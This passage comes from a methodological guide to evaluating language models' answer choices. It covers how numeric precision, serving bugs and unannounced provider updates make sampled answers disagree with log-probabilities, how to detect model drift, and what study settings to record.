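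Rounding limits how precise a log-probability can be. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. If the logits for A and B lie in that range, their gap can be 1.000 or 1.125 but not 1.10, so the choice rate can be 0.731 or 0.755 but not 0.75. If the sampler uses the same rounded logits, its samples will also follow the rounded rate, so drawing more of them won't reveal the error.

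A fault in the serving system can also make samples disagree with log-probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that degraded Claude's replies in August and September of that year. In one related fault, parts of the software worked at different precision and identified different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token was sometimes excluded. If this happened on the item about the short story, the model could still give A three times the probability of B while the decoder returned B. Claude doesn't provide log-probabilities, so an outside evaluator could not have checked the samples against them.

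Another bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same server, so some users got far more bad replies than others. Suppose the choice rate is 0.75 on the right servers and 0.50 on the wrong ones, and 16% of the samples come from the wrong ones. The sampled rate will be about 0.71, while a single log-probability reading will be either 0.75 or 0.50, depending on which server handles the request.

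### When the model changes during a study

Providers can also change the model or its software without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. In controlled tests on small open models, this method could detect a change as small as one step of further training.

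The researchers flagged 37 suspected changes on the live endpoints, 34 of them on models with public weights. Using a model with public weights does not guarantee a fixed system, because each company that hosts the model can choose its own number format and software. No provider confirmed any change, so the count could be too high or too low, although the threshold for flagging one was strict. Endpoints averaged 0.86 suspected changes per year. At that rate, a 30-day study has about a 7% chance of spanning a change if it uses one endpoint and about a 50% chance if it uses ten. Rates differed widely between providers, and the researchers flagged no changes at OpenAI.

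A change of this kind can make the two routes seem to disagree. Suppose an evaluator reads a probability of 0.75 for A, the candid answer, on Monday. On Wednesday the provider updates the model, and the logit gap falls from 1.10 to 0.70. On Friday the evaluator draws 1,000 single-letter answers and gets 668 As. That is six standard deviations below the expected 750, since the standard deviation is about 14. The evaluator could spend days looking for a bug in correct scoring code. If the update had come halfway through the sampling, the count would have been about 709, still three standard deviations too low.

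The same problem arises without any update when the two measurements come from different servers. For example, an evaluator might read log-probabilities from a local copy of an open model and buy samples from a company that serves a compressed version. To separate drift from a real disagreement, the evaluator can use one endpoint for both measurements and alternate between them throughout the study. Drift then shifts both results together over time, while a fault in one method leaves a gap between them for the whole study.

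Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers a test that needs only the answers. To find prompts on which the top two tokens are almost tied, the researchers send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They later repeat these prompts and check whether the mix of answers has changed.

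Near-ties work well because a low temperature magnifies small changes. At a temperature of 0.01, an update that raises the logit of one of two tied tokens by 0.01 increases that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If one token leads by a whole logit, the same update has no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts for most of the endpoints they tested, and estimate that their method costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that use only the answers. Detecting a change doesn't measure how much the choice rates moved, so the evaluator still has to repeat some of the study's own items.

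### What to record

To let someone else reconstruct the apparatus, a study has to record it for each request, since settings and systems can change partway through.

| Part of the apparatus | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text or tokens, including the system prompt, chat template, language and any prefilled words |
| Options | Their wording, labels and order in each request, and any neutral answers |
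| Access path | Provider, endpoint, client program and version, exact model identifier |
| Decoding | Temperature, truncation, penalties, length limit and which values were defaults |
| Reasoning | The setting, the token budget and whether the model reasoned in each reply |
| Log-probabilities | All returned tokens and values, answer mass, and whether temperature scaling came first |
| Serving system | Date and time; for a local model, also the weights file, number format, processors, batch size and software version |
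| Scoring | Raw replies, the parsing code and its version, and counts of refusals and failures |
| Drift | Repeated readings of a few fixed prompts, from before, during and after the study |

Won and colleagues, for example, list client versions, model identifiers, collection dates and token budgets. They kept two sets of results apart because one allowed 8,000 tokens per reply and the other 16,000. They also saved the raw replies, which exposed two errors in their analysis. A parsing fault had given Gemini a concentration index of 0.11, whereas a clean collection gave 0.80. On one dilemma, their code had extracted answer letters from 26 replies in which Haiku refused or hedged (such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B") and had counted the dilemma as locked.

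A provider may hide a client's system prompt, the number format or the batch size, and Opus 4.8 doesn't let users set a temperature. The evaluator should list any unknown setting as unknown rather than assume the usual default. Another team can check every log-probability from an open model directly by loading the same weights file in FP32, but with a commercial model they can only repeat the requests later. The fixed prompts are then the best way to tell whether they are still measuring the same system.
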